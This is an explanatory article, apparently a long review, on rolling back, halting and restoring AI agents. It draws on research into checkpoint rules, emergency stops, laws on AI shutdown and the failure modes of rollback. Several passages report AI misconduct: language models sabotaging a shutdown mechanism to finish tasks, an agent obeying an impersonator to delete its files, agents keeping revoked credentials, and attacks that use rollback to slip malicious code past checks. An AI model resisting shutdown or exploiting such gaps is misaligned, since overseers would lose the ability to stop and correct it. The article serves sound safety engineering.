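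The rule discarded 14.6 times fewer steps than a full restart, and the small difference in quality between the two could be chance. The timing of the change favored the rule, however. The change arrived right after the first K action, at step 9, so the rule could preserve a lot of work while undoing almost nothing. In a separate experiment with a scripted stand-in for the model, Zhai and colleagues let the change arrive after all the K and X actions. The rule then discarded 2.10 steps and the restart 7.67, a ratio of less than four.

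Discarding fewer steps didn't reduce computing either. Runs with the rule used about 137,000 tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes), compared with 117,000 for a restart.

The evidence that rollback improves the result is weaker than the evidence that it saves work. On average, the rule scored higher than continuing with the new request, but when the DeepSeek results are split by the share of reversible tools, it was ahead at only one of the four levels. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the rule scored 2.07, while ignoring the user's change scored 2.08. StreamBench also used simulated tools that came labelled with their class, so it can't show how often a real hotel refuses a refund or a designer misclassifies a tool.

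### Redoing one part of a task

The earliest-conflict rule drops everything after the return point. Often only one part of a task has failed, and the agent could redo that part and keep the rest. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines when this is sound. In its example, an assistant first reads three people's calendars and proposes meeting times, then picks a time and sends the invitations. The first part turns out to have used an outdated calendar. The software can restore and rerun that part without any technical problem, but the new list of times may not include the one in the invitations already sent.

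DART, the recovery system they built, goes through four steps before it restores anything:

1. It locates the failed instance, meaning one particular run of one subtask. The identifier consists of the type of subtask, the item it concerns and a counter for repeated attempts. Without the counter, two instances matched in one scheduling test, and restoring the older one would have erased a value that had since been refined.
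2. It certifies the points from which that instance could safely continue. Each point must belong to exactly one instance, come after a complete handover of results, repeat nothing outside the instance and respect the rules on side effects. These tests can reject a point that the agent's control program allows, such as one that marks a stop on a route as ready before anyone has chosen the place.
3. It attaches checkpoints to the certified points, and one to the start of the instance.
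4. It restores the newest of these checkpoints that passes two checks. No committed later subtask may have used the output that the rollback would discard, and the rollback may not cross a forbidden side effect. If no checkpoint passes, DART reruns the whole task.

To find out whether one subtask depends on another, DART compares what they read and wrote. Subtask q depends on subtask p if

W(p) ∩ R(q) ≠ ∅

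which means that at least one item p wrote is among the items q read. The lists are deliberately generous, so DART may block a rollback that would have been harmless. In the calendar example, the second part read the proposed times and has already sent the invitations, so DART refuses to redo the first part alone.

Yang and colleagues describe rerunning the whole task as always safe, which seems too strong for this example. A rerun makes the assistant's own records consistent, but the old invitations are still in three inboxes, and the participants will end up with two sets unless someone withdraws the first.

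The main experiments covered navigation, filling in a schedule and fault diagnosis, all with agents based on language models. The researchers caused failures at chosen points, and in the most telling cases the agent had already committed work that it needed to keep. Every successful method is shown with the median number of actions it had to repeat:

| Domain | Rerun the whole task | Restart the failed subtask from its beginning | DART |
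|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 18 | failed | 1 |
| Schedule | 29 | failed | 1 |
| Diagnosis | 16.5 | failed | 2 |

DART took 1 to 3 seconds to get the agent back to its next milestone, compared with 21 to 35 seconds for a full rerun. In ordinary cases without committed work, restarting the subtask worked just as well as DART and repeated the same number of actions. Yang and colleagues also built a recovery controller on LangGraph. It failed in the schedule cases with committed work, where DART succeeded, but did about as well as DART in navigation.

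Across five domains, 47 attempted recoveries reached the final check. DART allowed 35, all of which were safe, and blocked 12, all of which would have been unsafe. With so few cases, a true rate of unsafe recoveries as high as 8% among those allowed would be compatible with seeing none, even if the 35 were a random sample. The researchers also wrote the specifications that defined "safe", without independent review.

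A larger limit is that DART handles only failures that are evident at the step where they happen, such as a timeout or a missing input. Yang and colleagues exclude silent faults and the search for root causes. DART would not detect the price-list agent's conversion at 9:05 or the outdated calendar in its own example. Some other monitor has to detect such faults and identify the subtask responsible.

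### When the earlier version was the dangerous one

On 1 August 2012 the US stock broker Knight Capital went back to an earlier version of its software that was not safe to run. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, described the events in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

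Knight's order router, which ran on eight servers, split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The servers still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was used to stop Power Peg once a customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would not stop when an order was filled, but this did no harm as long as nothing activated it.

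In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a trading programme due to start on 1 August. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers. When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold.

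Knight's staff could see large positions building up, but they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from because the account holding them collected trades from several sources. There was an earlier clue in 97 emails that an internal system had sent from about 8:01, well before the 9:30 opening. The emails mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

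In one attempt to stop the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, a normal response when trouble starts right after an update. But customers' orders still carried the flag, which activated Power Peg in the older version, so the seven healthy servers began to do what the eighth was doing. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC found that the removal made matters worse but didn't estimate how much of the loss it caused.

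The old version had contained the broken function for seven years. It ran without trouble in July only because no flagged orders were arriving to test it. The safe state that morning was the new version, on the seven servers that had received it.

### Conditions for a valid return point

A checkpoint is a valid return point if it meets four conditions:

1. It precedes the cause. A check that looks only for the symptom can pass a checkpoint that already contains the bad decision or the misread instruction behind it.
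2. It is internally consistent. All its parts have to describe the same history, and after the restore every machine has to be running the same version. Agbedo and Qu (2026), in *State-Machine Governance of Adaptive Enforcement*, simulated changes to security rules across several enforcement points. With a scripted operator procedure, 2 of 36 scenarios ended in a split state. With a procedure that checked whether all the points had reached the intended state, none did.
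3. It is still valid in the present environment. Permissions, prices, message formats and incoming requests may all have changed since the save. Testing the old version on a sample of today's inputs, with its outputs disconnected, would reveal a problem like Knight's.
4. No committed work depends on what the rollback discards. If some does, that work has to be undone or compensated for as well.

These conditions can conflict. An older checkpoint is more likely to precede the cause, but the environment has had longer to change since then, and more committed work is likely to depend on the steps that a return would discard. Sometimes no checkpoint meets all four conditions. If the shop has a copy of the price-list agent's state from 8:45, that copy precedes the mislabelled table. But if the customer has since ordered from the emailed list and the shop has accepted the order, the copy fails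 the fourth condition. The shop can still restore it if someone adds the accepted order to the restored record and settles with the customer which price applies.

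## Emergency-halt signals and how quickly they take effect

Finding a valid return point can take hours, and a system that keeps running in the meantime adds to the damage. Knight's router kept trading for about 45 minutes while staff looked for the cause. An emergency halt, a signal that overrides normal operation and stops the system, therefore usually has to come before the investigation. Even a good halt signal doesn't take effect immediately, and the system can send more emails during the delay.

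### From trigger to standstill

A halt has five stages:

1. Detection: a sensor, a monitoring program or a person notices the fault.
2. Decision: a person or an automatic rule judges that the fault justifies a stop.
3. Transmission: the command travels over a wire, a radio link or a network to the part that can carry it out.
4. Actuation: the brakes close, or the program stops issuing instructions.
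5. Confirmation: an independent measurement shows that the system has stopped. For a car this can be the wheel speed. For an agent it can be the log of a separate server that handles all its calls to other services.

Deciding to halt a system can take longer than all the other steps combined. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people and institutions halt running technology, describes a February 2026 accident at a subway station near Boston. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The campaign may have helped, but two accidents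 are too few to tell.

Confirming that an agent has halted takes longer than it might seem. If the agent's program retries failed calls after 60 seconds, ten seconds without a log entry is little evidence that it has stopped, because it may be waiting to retry.

### What happens during the delay

A vehicle's stopping distance is

s = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the vehicle covers 7.5 metres before the brakes act and 22.5 metres while braking, or 30 metres in all. It comes to rest 3.5 seconds after the trigger.

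Each further second of delay adds 15 metres. If the sensors can detect an obstacle only 40 metres ahead, detection, decision and transmission must take no more than about 1.2 seconds in total. At twice the speed, the stopping distance is 105 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Perez likewise notes that no rule can shorten the time a train needs to brake, but a speed limit or a minimum gap between trains can make that time good enough.

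For software agents, the number of further calls is

calls = number of agents × calls per second × delay

Twenty agents that each make 2 calls a second complete 120 more calls during a 3-second stop delay. If each call takes a second, another 40 are in progress when the agents stop sending, and those may complete too.

| Agents | Calls per second, each | Stop delay | Further calls |
|---|---|---|---|
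| 20 | 2 | 3 seconds | 120 |
| 20 | 2 | 30 seconds | 1,200 |
| 20 | 2 | 30 minutes | 72,000 |

### Oversight that is faster than the system

The half-hour delay in the last row comes from OpenAI's published description of its own monitoring. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) draws on that description and other public documents to model the controls of an imaginary AI company that uses coding agents internally. It also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic describe reviewing sessions only after they end, and some of the tasks last hours or a whole day. A fault in the first minute of an eight-hour session could go unreviewed for more than eight hours. Automatic classifiers that block risky actions as they happen cover part of this gap.

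Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis is a method for examining every command a controller can give and identifying how it could cause harm by being absent, wrong, mistimed or cut short. One hazard found this way is a kill command that arrives after the agent has produced something harmful. The command may be late because the approval procedure is too slow, the alarm sits in a queue, or another team has to pass the command on. Sometimes the command arrives promptly, but automatic pipelines have already picked up the bad code.

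From this hazard and related ones, Carlucci and colleagues derive three requirements:

- Detecting and stopping a safety-relevant action must take less time than the system's "operational velocity" allows.
- If oversight falls behind, the company must notice the gap and slow the agents down or hold back their output.
- If harm has already resulted, the company must halt the system, audit everything it did in the unsupervised period, repair the harm and change the design before the system runs again.

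The first requirement compares a time with a speed, so it needs interpretation. A sensible reading is that oversight must finish before the action can do harm. A 30-minute delay is short enough for code released once a week, but far too long for an email. The second requirement addresses cases like the email, but meeting it can slow the agents considerably. To stay within 120 calls during a 30-minute delay, each of the twenty agents could make only one call every five minutes.

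Carlucci and colleagues present these as candidate hazards and don't claim that any company has suffered them. A language model drafted about 250 scenarios, which the researchers checked and then condensed with the help of a second instance of the model. The finding about authority is better supported, since anyone can check it against the published documents. These name an officer who can allow a model into internal use before its audit is complete. They don't identify anyone who can pause or restrict the model, although a company may have such a person without disclosing it.

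### Priority, latching and heartbeats

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, requires that a single human action can start one and that it overrides all other functions. In software, this rules out sending the halt through the same queue as ordinary tasks, because it would have to wait behind them, and the queue is longest when the system is in trouble.

The halt should also work without the cooperation of the system it stops. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The tasks were artificial, and models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time in a different benchmark built from everyday situations. Both rates are too high to rely on asking the model to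 stop. But a model only produces text, which an ordinary program turns into actions, so revoking that program's passwords or cutting its connection works whatever the model writes.

Separate safety equipment needs protection of its own. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that could reprogram the controllers responsible for shutting the plant down safely. They found it only because it had accidentally triggered a shutdown.

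Agents can also obey too easily. In another case in Perez's study, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, and an agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator rights. A stop command sent over a network therefore needs proof of who sent it. A button on a machine doesn't, because the person pressing it is physically there and may have only seconds to act.

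Latching means the halt stays in force after the person lets go of the button or the fault signal disappears. Without it, a reading that hovers around its alarm limit would stop and start the machine repeatedly, possibly while someone has a hand inside. To end the halt, a person has to reset it deliberately, and even then the machine doesn't start until it receives a separate command.

An agent's latch can be a stored flag that its program checks before every action. Like the safe-state buffer, the flag should be stored outside the recovery boundary, or a rollback would clear the halt. Many servers run a manager program that restarts crashed programs. The manager must also check the flag, or it will restart a killed agent.

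A heartbeat lets a machine stop even when a stop command can't reach it. The supervisor sends the machine a short message at regular intervals, and the machine stops itself when the messages cease. Process plants commonly apply the same principle by wiring safety systems so that a loss of power or signal triggers a shutdown.

Suppose a remotely supervised vehicle expects a heartbeat message every 0.1 seconds and starts to brake after 0.35 seconds without one. It tolerates two lost messages in a row, and at 15 metres per second it travels at most 5.25 metres between the loss of the link and the start of braking. If the radio loses 1% of messages at random, three in a row will go missing about once every 28 hours and stop the vehicle unnecessarily. Waiting 0.45 seconds reduces these false stops to about one every four months but adds 1.5 metres to the maximum distance travelled before braking.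 Real radio losses come in bursts, so false stops would be more frequent.

Short-lived access works the same way for agents. If an agent's passwords expire every minute unless a supervisor renews them, the agent loses access within a minute of losing its supervisor. Carlucci and colleagues list as a hazard the opposite case, in which a controller withdraws a permission but the agent keeps using a credential it stored before the change.

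### Stop categories, and the danger of cutting the power

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop:

| Category | What happens | Allowed as an emergency stop under ISO 13850 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts is off immediately | Yes |
| 1 | The machine brakes under control, then the power goes off | Yes |
| 2 | The machine brakes under control and the power stays on | No |

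Category 2 suits ordinary pauses, such as a robot arm waiting for the next part. It is unsuitable for an emergency because the machine stays powered, so a faulty controller could set it moving again.

Category 0 is the simplest stop and depends on the fewest components, but it isn't always the fastest or safest. A heavy saw blade without a mechanical brake keeps spinning after the power goes off, while a category 1 stop can use the motor to slow it. A robot arm that loses power may drop its load. A drone that loses rotor power at 50 metres falls for about three seconds and hits the ground at roughly 110 km/h.

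Escalators show the compromise on a smaller scale. When there was no emergency, Washington's transit system stopped its escalators gently, over a distance of up to 60 inches (1.5 metres). The emergency button stopped the steps at once, which could throw riders off balance. In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can cause the accident it was meant to prevent, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. Trained operators and automatic systems therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order. Under US workplace law, even a court order that halts an operation because of imminent danger must let the people needed for a safe and orderly shutdown stay.

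A controlled stop needs working controls and a safe place to end. Engineers of self-driving cars call that end point a minimal risk condition. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while trying to reach one.

### Cancelling, pausing and killing an agent

Software has rough equivalents of the three categories:

| Method | What happens | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel | The program receives a request to stop, tidies up and exits | A hung or uncooperative program ignores the request |
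| Pause | The operating system freezes the program with its memory intact | The program keeps its locks, and its connections may time out |
| Kill | The operating system ends the program at once | Nothing gets tidied up |

In a common compromise, similar to category 1, the operator cancels first and kills whatever is still running after a grace period. If the twenty agents above can keep working during that period, they will make 400 more calls in ten seconds. It is better to block new calls first, at a server the agents don't control, and let through only those needed for cleanup.

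Each method can leave something behind, and several of these remnants appear among the scenarios that Carlucci and colleagues list.

A request is in flight when the agent has sent it but has not yet received an answer. If the price-list agent stops just after asking a mail server to send a message, the message may go out anyway. The agent's record then shows an attempt without a result, and whoever resumes the work has to check with the mail server whether the message was sent.

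A lock gives one program exclusive use of a file or a database record. The operating system usually releases its own locks when a program ends, but a lock the agent recorded with an outside service can remain and keep other programs waiting. Pausing the agent also keeps them waiting for as long as the pause lasts.

Half-finished changes are worst when the destructive part comes first. If an agent deletes the old price list and then writes the new one, a kill between the two steps leaves the shop with no prices. Databases avoid this by undoing unfinished transactions. With ordinary files, the agent can write the new list under a temporary name and swap the names at the end, so a complete list always exists.

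An agent may also have launched other programs, called child processes. On many systems, these keep running after the agent stops, and any tasks it scheduled for later still run. If each agent runs in a container, an enclosed environment that the operator can shut down as a unit, shutting it down also stops the child processes on that machine, but not jobs the agent started on someone else's machine.

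Other agents may be acting on messages from the agent that triggered the alarm. Halting only that agent would leave the others carrying out its bad instructions, so the halt has to cover the whole group or at least cut communication between its members.

Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt an agent, and none of them stops everything:

| Where the halt applies | Who usually controls it | What can continue or remain |
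|---|---|---|
| The language model | Model provider | Instructions it has already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | The organisation using the agent | Retries, or the same task through another tool |
| The server running the agent's program | That organisation or a cloud company | A new copy started elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The agent's program and the calls it has made |
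| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Existing computing, since export rules govern only who may acquire chips |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects elsewhere, possibly with damaged logs |

The organisation that notices the fault may control only one or two of these. It needs to know beforehand whom to call about the rest, and in what order. Cutting the power first, for instance, could destroy the log of sent emails.

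### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has a rule about stopping in Article 14(4)(e). Providers of high-risk AI systems must build them so that the people overseeing them can intervene, or use a stop button or similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed it. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, a law firm's summary, there are now two dates:

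- 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants.
- 2 August 2028 for systems that count as high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a lift.

The postponement also covers the duty of deployers (the organisations that use these systems) to suspend a system when they have reason to think it presents a risk. Systems in the first group that are on the market before that group's date generally come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them later, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The price-list agent would probably not count as high-risk.

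Perez compared forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding stop requirement in only seven. Three of the seven deal with stopping a system in operation; the others mostly suspend a service or a licence. The three divide the power differently:

- In the EU, the overseer can press the button and the deployer must suspend use. Public authorities can order a system off the market, but they have no power over the button.
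- In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.
- In Vietnam, developers and providers must respond to a serious incident by fixing, suspending or recalling the system, and the authorities can also require a suspension.

None of the forty provides for a halt at several of the six places at once or sets the order of the steps. The AI Act doesn't define a "safe state" or require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. Only a Chinese regulation on human-like chatbots requires a provider to store the relevant records when it stops a service because of a major security threat.

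Legal authority to stop a system is of little use if nobody has built a way to stop it. Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms. In about 80% of them, nothing stopped the system. In 632 cases a stop would have been possible, but legal authority was missing in 506 of them and technical means in the other 126. Among highly autonomous systems, technical means were missing more often, in 30 cases compared with 5 for legal authority.

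The totals depend partly on a fixed coding rule that assigned most harms from AI-generated media to the legal group. Perez also checked 24 cases on which both models agreed and overruled them in five. Because the database records harms, it would usually omit a stop that worked in time, so the 80% doesn't measure how often stops fail.

The largest omission is that no instrument in the survey specifies who may return a stopped system to service, or on what evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown and require the company to preserve the model and its records. The bill sets no time limit for the order or conditions for ending it.

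One actual shutdown took place without such rules. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, citing a demonstrated method of bypassing their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It then trained a classifier to block the method, the government checked the fix, and access returned in stages until 1 July.

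Perez wants the law to require something similar. An authority issuing an emergency order would have to identify the activity to stop, give its reasons, state the conditions for resuming and name who may certify that they are met. The order would expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that it was necessary. The shop could write down such conditions for the price-list agent in advance: the exchange-rate table is correct, the log accounts for every email, and a named person has reset the latch.

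## Restoring a software agent and letting it continue

Once an agent has stopped and someone has chosen a checkpoint, loading it usually takes a single command. Tools differ in how much of the earlier state they restore. Whether the agent then does better depends largely on what it learns about the failed attempt and about any external effects that the rollback did not undo.

### What four tools save, and for how long

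The defaults below come from documentation that Wu and colleagues read in August 2026. New versions may change them.

| Tool | What it saves | When it saves | How long it keeps the copies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results, pending steps | After each round of steps, if the developer has switched saving on | No default limit | Files and running programs |
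| Cline | All project files, each copy linked to a point in the task history | After file changes and terminal commands, without any setup | No default limit | Running programs, installed software, files outside the project |
| Hermes | Project files | Before file changes and commands it recognises as destructive, if the user has switched saving on | 20 copies per project, 500 MB for all projects together | As for Cline, plus any single file over 10 MB |
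| E2B | The whole file system and memory of a cloud machine | When the developer's code asks for it | Until somebody deletes them | Everything outside that machine |

If the price-list agent ran on LangGraph, returning it to its 9:00 checkpoint would restore its conversation but leave the converted prices on the disk. LangGraph would then repeat every step after the checkpoint, including calls to the language model and other tools, so the agent would probably convert the already converted prices again.

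Hermes saves at most one copy of each folder per turn. If the agent changes the price list five times while answering one request, Hermes saves only the version from before the first change. It wouldn't restore a 12 MB product database, although it would restore the smaller files beside it. Hermes also removes only the latest turn from the conversation, however old the restored copy is. If it restores files from three turns ago, the agent's conversation still includes work from two turns that is no longer in the files.

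E2B starts a new machine from the saved copy rather than rewinding the existing one, so the operator also has to shut down the faulty machine. Otherwise, two copies of the agent may work at once.

Many agents also have a long-term memory, which carries facts from one conversation to the next and which these checkpoints can miss. Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents, can rewind a conversation, but *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rewind doesn't restore information stored for the user or for the whole application. If the price-list agent had noted at 9:05 that the shop's customers pay in dollars, the note would survive the rewind and could mislead the agent again the next day. The paper's addition to the kit, also called ChronoMem, copies the entire memory at every write, and after a rollback the agent can read only the restored version.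 A user can ask for an earlier version in ordinary words, and the software searches short descriptions of the saved versions for the best match.

### Undoing a change after other people have continued working

Other people may have changed the same files between the save and the rollback. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested what happens to their work. A test program edited a small text file as an agent might, and in some cases a second writer then edited it too. The researchers compared three ways to undo the agent's edit:

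- Whole-file restoration puts the saved copy back.
- A guarded restoration does the same, but only if nobody has touched the file since the agent's edit.
- A three-way merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the present file. From these it works out what the agent changed and removes only that.

| After the agent's edit | Whole-file restoration | Guarded restoration | Three-way merge |
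|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| Somebody edits another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit, keeps the later one |
| Somebody edits the same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

Each result was the same for all four files in the test. If a colleague of the shopkeeper had added new opening hours to the price list at 9:15, restoring the 9:00 copy would delete them, while a merge would keep them. But a merge compares text, not meaning, so if the colleague had read the wrong prices and added "nothing over 50 euros", the merge would keep that sentence too.

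The researchers also tested Git, which stores work as commits, or saved versions of the project. Git's soft reset command moves the project's history back by one commit without changing the files. The researchers had listed it in their catalogue of agent tools as a way to undo a commit exactly. It worked for ordinary commits but failed in two other situations.

The soft reset did not fully undo a commit that finished a merge of two lines of work. While a merge is pending, Git keeps markers that record which lines the next commit will join. The reset restored the files and the history but not these markers, so a new commit would look like ordinary work, with no record of the merge.

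In the other situation, a contributor had made a commit after the agent's. Rolling back one commit removed the contributor's commit from the history and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file remained on the disk. A guard that checked who had made the latest commit prevented this by blocking the rollback.

In SQLite, a small database stored in a single file, the built-in rollback command could not undo the agent's updates because the agent's tool had committed each one before returning an answer. It worked better to save the old value and then run an instruction such as "set the price back to 10 if it is still 12". This restored the row the agent had changed, kept later edits to other rows, and did nothing if somebody had since changed the same row.

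In another SQLite test, the agent created a table, somebody else added a row to it, and the undo deleted the whole table. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a check that only compared the database before the agent's change and after the undo would have passed, even though the other person's row was lost.

An agent that closes a browser tab can also destroy text a person has typed but not sent. Reopening the tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost unsaved text from a rich text editor, which allows formatting. When the web page stored the draft at every change, the text came back in all three. The browsers ran under different conditions, so the comparison doesn't show that Safari is worse in general.

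These were all small artificial cases, chosen to test particular claims about undoing, so they don't show how often recovery fails in practice. The writers also took turns editing, so the cases didn't test overlapping edits. A guard that checks a file before overwriting it could still erase an edit saved between the check and the write.

### A scan result that outlives the scanned files

Rollback can be dangerous even when nobody else has changed anything. Suppose a coding agent has to remove malicious code from a project, scan the result and release it. Its rollback tool saves the files but not the agent's working record.

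| Time | Event | Files | Agent's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Tool saves the files | Malicious | Clean, scan, release |
| 10:05 | Agent removes the code | Clean | Code removed |
| 10:10 | Scan passes | Clean | Scan passed |
| 10:12 | Release fails halfway, and the user restores the 10:00 files | Malicious | Scan passed |
| 10:13 | Agent resumes and releases the project | Malicious | Released |

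As with the vulnerable file and its note of passed tests, each part was genuine, but the scan result was for files that no longer existed. One remedy is to store the result with a checksum of the scanned files. Before the release, an ordinary program recomputes the checksum and requires a new scan if it differs.

Wu and colleagues call the property that broke here execution continuity. Whatever the agent carries across a rollback must still fit together as one valid history. They describe five ways to lose it:

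1. Incomplete coverage: the checkpoint omits something that later work relies on, like the agent's record in the scan example. The omitted part can also end up too old. If a crash wipes a temporary disk and the system rebuilds the files from a template, the restored record may say that somebody has validated them.
2. Inconsistent parts: the restored parts come from different moments. In Cline this can happen on purpose, because the user can restore the files and keep the task history.
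3. A changed outside world: the restored record relies on facts that are no longer true. Vague wording makes this more likely. The researchers found 1,357 phrases in agents' records whose meaning depended on outside circumstances, including 222 uses of "now". "Use the current exchange rate" means something different after a rollback the next day, so the record should contain the rate and its date.
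4. A different replay: the agent repeats the steps after the checkpoint, and the language model chooses differently. An approval given for the original result may still be in force. A shopkeeper who approved one price list could find that the agent has published another.
5. Forgotten effects: the rollback erases the record of something that has already happened outside. Suppose an agent creates a new password for a cloud service and a rollback deletes its note of this. The agent creates another and manages that one, while the forgotten password goes on working.

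To measure how common these failures are, the researchers ran 347 tasks on each of five tools, 1,735 runs in all. The tools were the four above and CrewAI, a toolkit for teams of agents that saves the team's progress but not its files. In each run, they restored a randomly chosen checkpoint and checked what went wrong. The table gives the share of runs with each failure, and one run can have several.

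| Tool | Incomplete coverage | Inconsistent parts | Changed outside world | Different replay | Forgotten effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |
| All runs | 67% | 28% | 11% | 68% | 2% |

The results differ because the tools save different things. E2B copies the machine's files and memory together, so nothing inside the machine is missing or out of sync. Hermes and Cline save the files and the conversation separately, and the two end up not matching in about 70% of runs. No tool prevents the agent from acting differently when it is replayed, because no checkpoint includes the language model's next choice.

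The tools saved at different moments, so the table can't be used to rank them. For E2B, the researchers chose to save after every tool call. They also used a broad definition of relevance to security, counting any difference that could change the outcome of the task, so the figures don't mean that two thirds of rollbacks do harm. The 2% for forgotten effects is probably too low for an agent that sends messages and makes payments all day, since most of the test tasks involved only local files, databases or simulated rooms.

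Attackers can also provoke such failures. In demonstrations on Hermes, Cline and LangGraph, the researchers got malicious code past a check, diverted email and caused a double payment, all without altering a checkpoint.

### Remembering what has already happened outside

An agent that saves its state right after every outside action can still crash between the action and the save, and will then repeat the action after recovery. If it saves first and acts afterwards, a crash in between leaves a record of something that never happened. Wu and colleagues tried both orders in 96 small workflows with payments, messages and changes to online resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the save. Recovery failed in 90 cases when the agent acted first and in 93 when it saved first.

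The standard protection against repeats is an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request. The server stores the label with its answer. If the same label arrives again, the server returns the stored answer instead of acting again. This works for ordinary programs, which resend the identical request after a failure.

A restored agent usually writes a new request instead of repeating the original exactly. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACRFence* with a simulated bank that rejected repeated transfer references. Their agent made a transfer, crashed, returned to a checkpoint from before the transfer and tried again. In all ten trials it generated a new reference, and the bank paid twice. Ten runs without a restoration produced no duplicates. The trials used a single model, but other models can also vary from run to run because of rounding in the processors,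 even when set to choose the most likely word every time.

An ordinary program should therefore create the key and store it outside the recovery boundary before the request goes out. It could build the key from something stable, such as the invoice number. The server also has to keep keys for at least as long as the rollback window. If the shop can roll back a week but its bank deletes keys after a day, a restored agent can still pay last Monday's invoice twice. Ordinary email generally has no such protection, so the agent's operator needs a separate log of sent messages.

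ACRFence is a proposal for a log of this kind. It would sit between the agent and its tools and record every irreversible call. After a rollback, a second language model would compare each new call with the log, ignoring details that naturally vary, such as reference numbers and times. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the new call has the same purpose as an old one, the agent receives the recorded answer and nothing happens outside.
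- If the purpose differs, for example because the money would go to someone else, ACRFence blocks the call until the agent explicitly declares a new line of work.
- If the call relies on an approval or password that the agent has already used up, ACRFence warns the agent before it tries.

Zheng and colleagues had tested the problem but not yet built the solution, and they note that the comparing model can make mistakes or be deceived. A log also needs an entry both before and after each call, so that a call interrupted by a crash leaves a trace. None of the twelve agent frameworks the researchers surveyed guaranteed that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

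Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. For example, a checkpoint saved just after a manager approved a deletion still contains that approval after the agent has used it. In the same study, a service that checked only whether an approval was genuine accepted a used one in both trials, while a service that kept a list of used approvals refused them all. A user of Vault, a program that stores passwords and access tokens, has reported that a single-use token reappeared after somebody restored a snapshot.

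After a rollback, the safest course is to cancel every approval in the restored record and ask again. Each new approval should name the action, the recipient and the amount, so that it doesn't apply to anything else. Asking again takes people's time, and someone approving the same payment for the third time may stop reading the details, so it makes sense to ask again only for actions that affect the outside world.

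### Why the agent tends to repeat the fault

Rollback restores an agent's state but doesn't change its policy, the rule by which it chooses its next action from that state. A policy that always chooses the same action in the same state will repeat the mistake unless something outside the agent has changed. A language model's choices vary somewhat between attempts, but retrying helps only if the right action is reasonably likely. If the price-list agent picks the wrong currency nine times out of ten when it restarts from its 9:00 record, the chance that five fresh attempts all fail is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

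The replays in the five-tool study differed from the original run in 68% of cases, but a replay that differs isn't necessarily correct. In the simulated bank, the agent changed the transfer reference every time but still made the second payment.

Something therefore has to change before the agent continues. The operator can repair a faulty input, such as the exchange-rate table, tell the agent what went wrong, or remove some of its permissions.

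### Keeping a memory of the failed attempt

In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that saves the conversation and the working folder together each time the language model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a short summary of what it tried and what it should do differently. The system restores the files and the conversation from that checkpoint, adds the summary and lets the agent continue.

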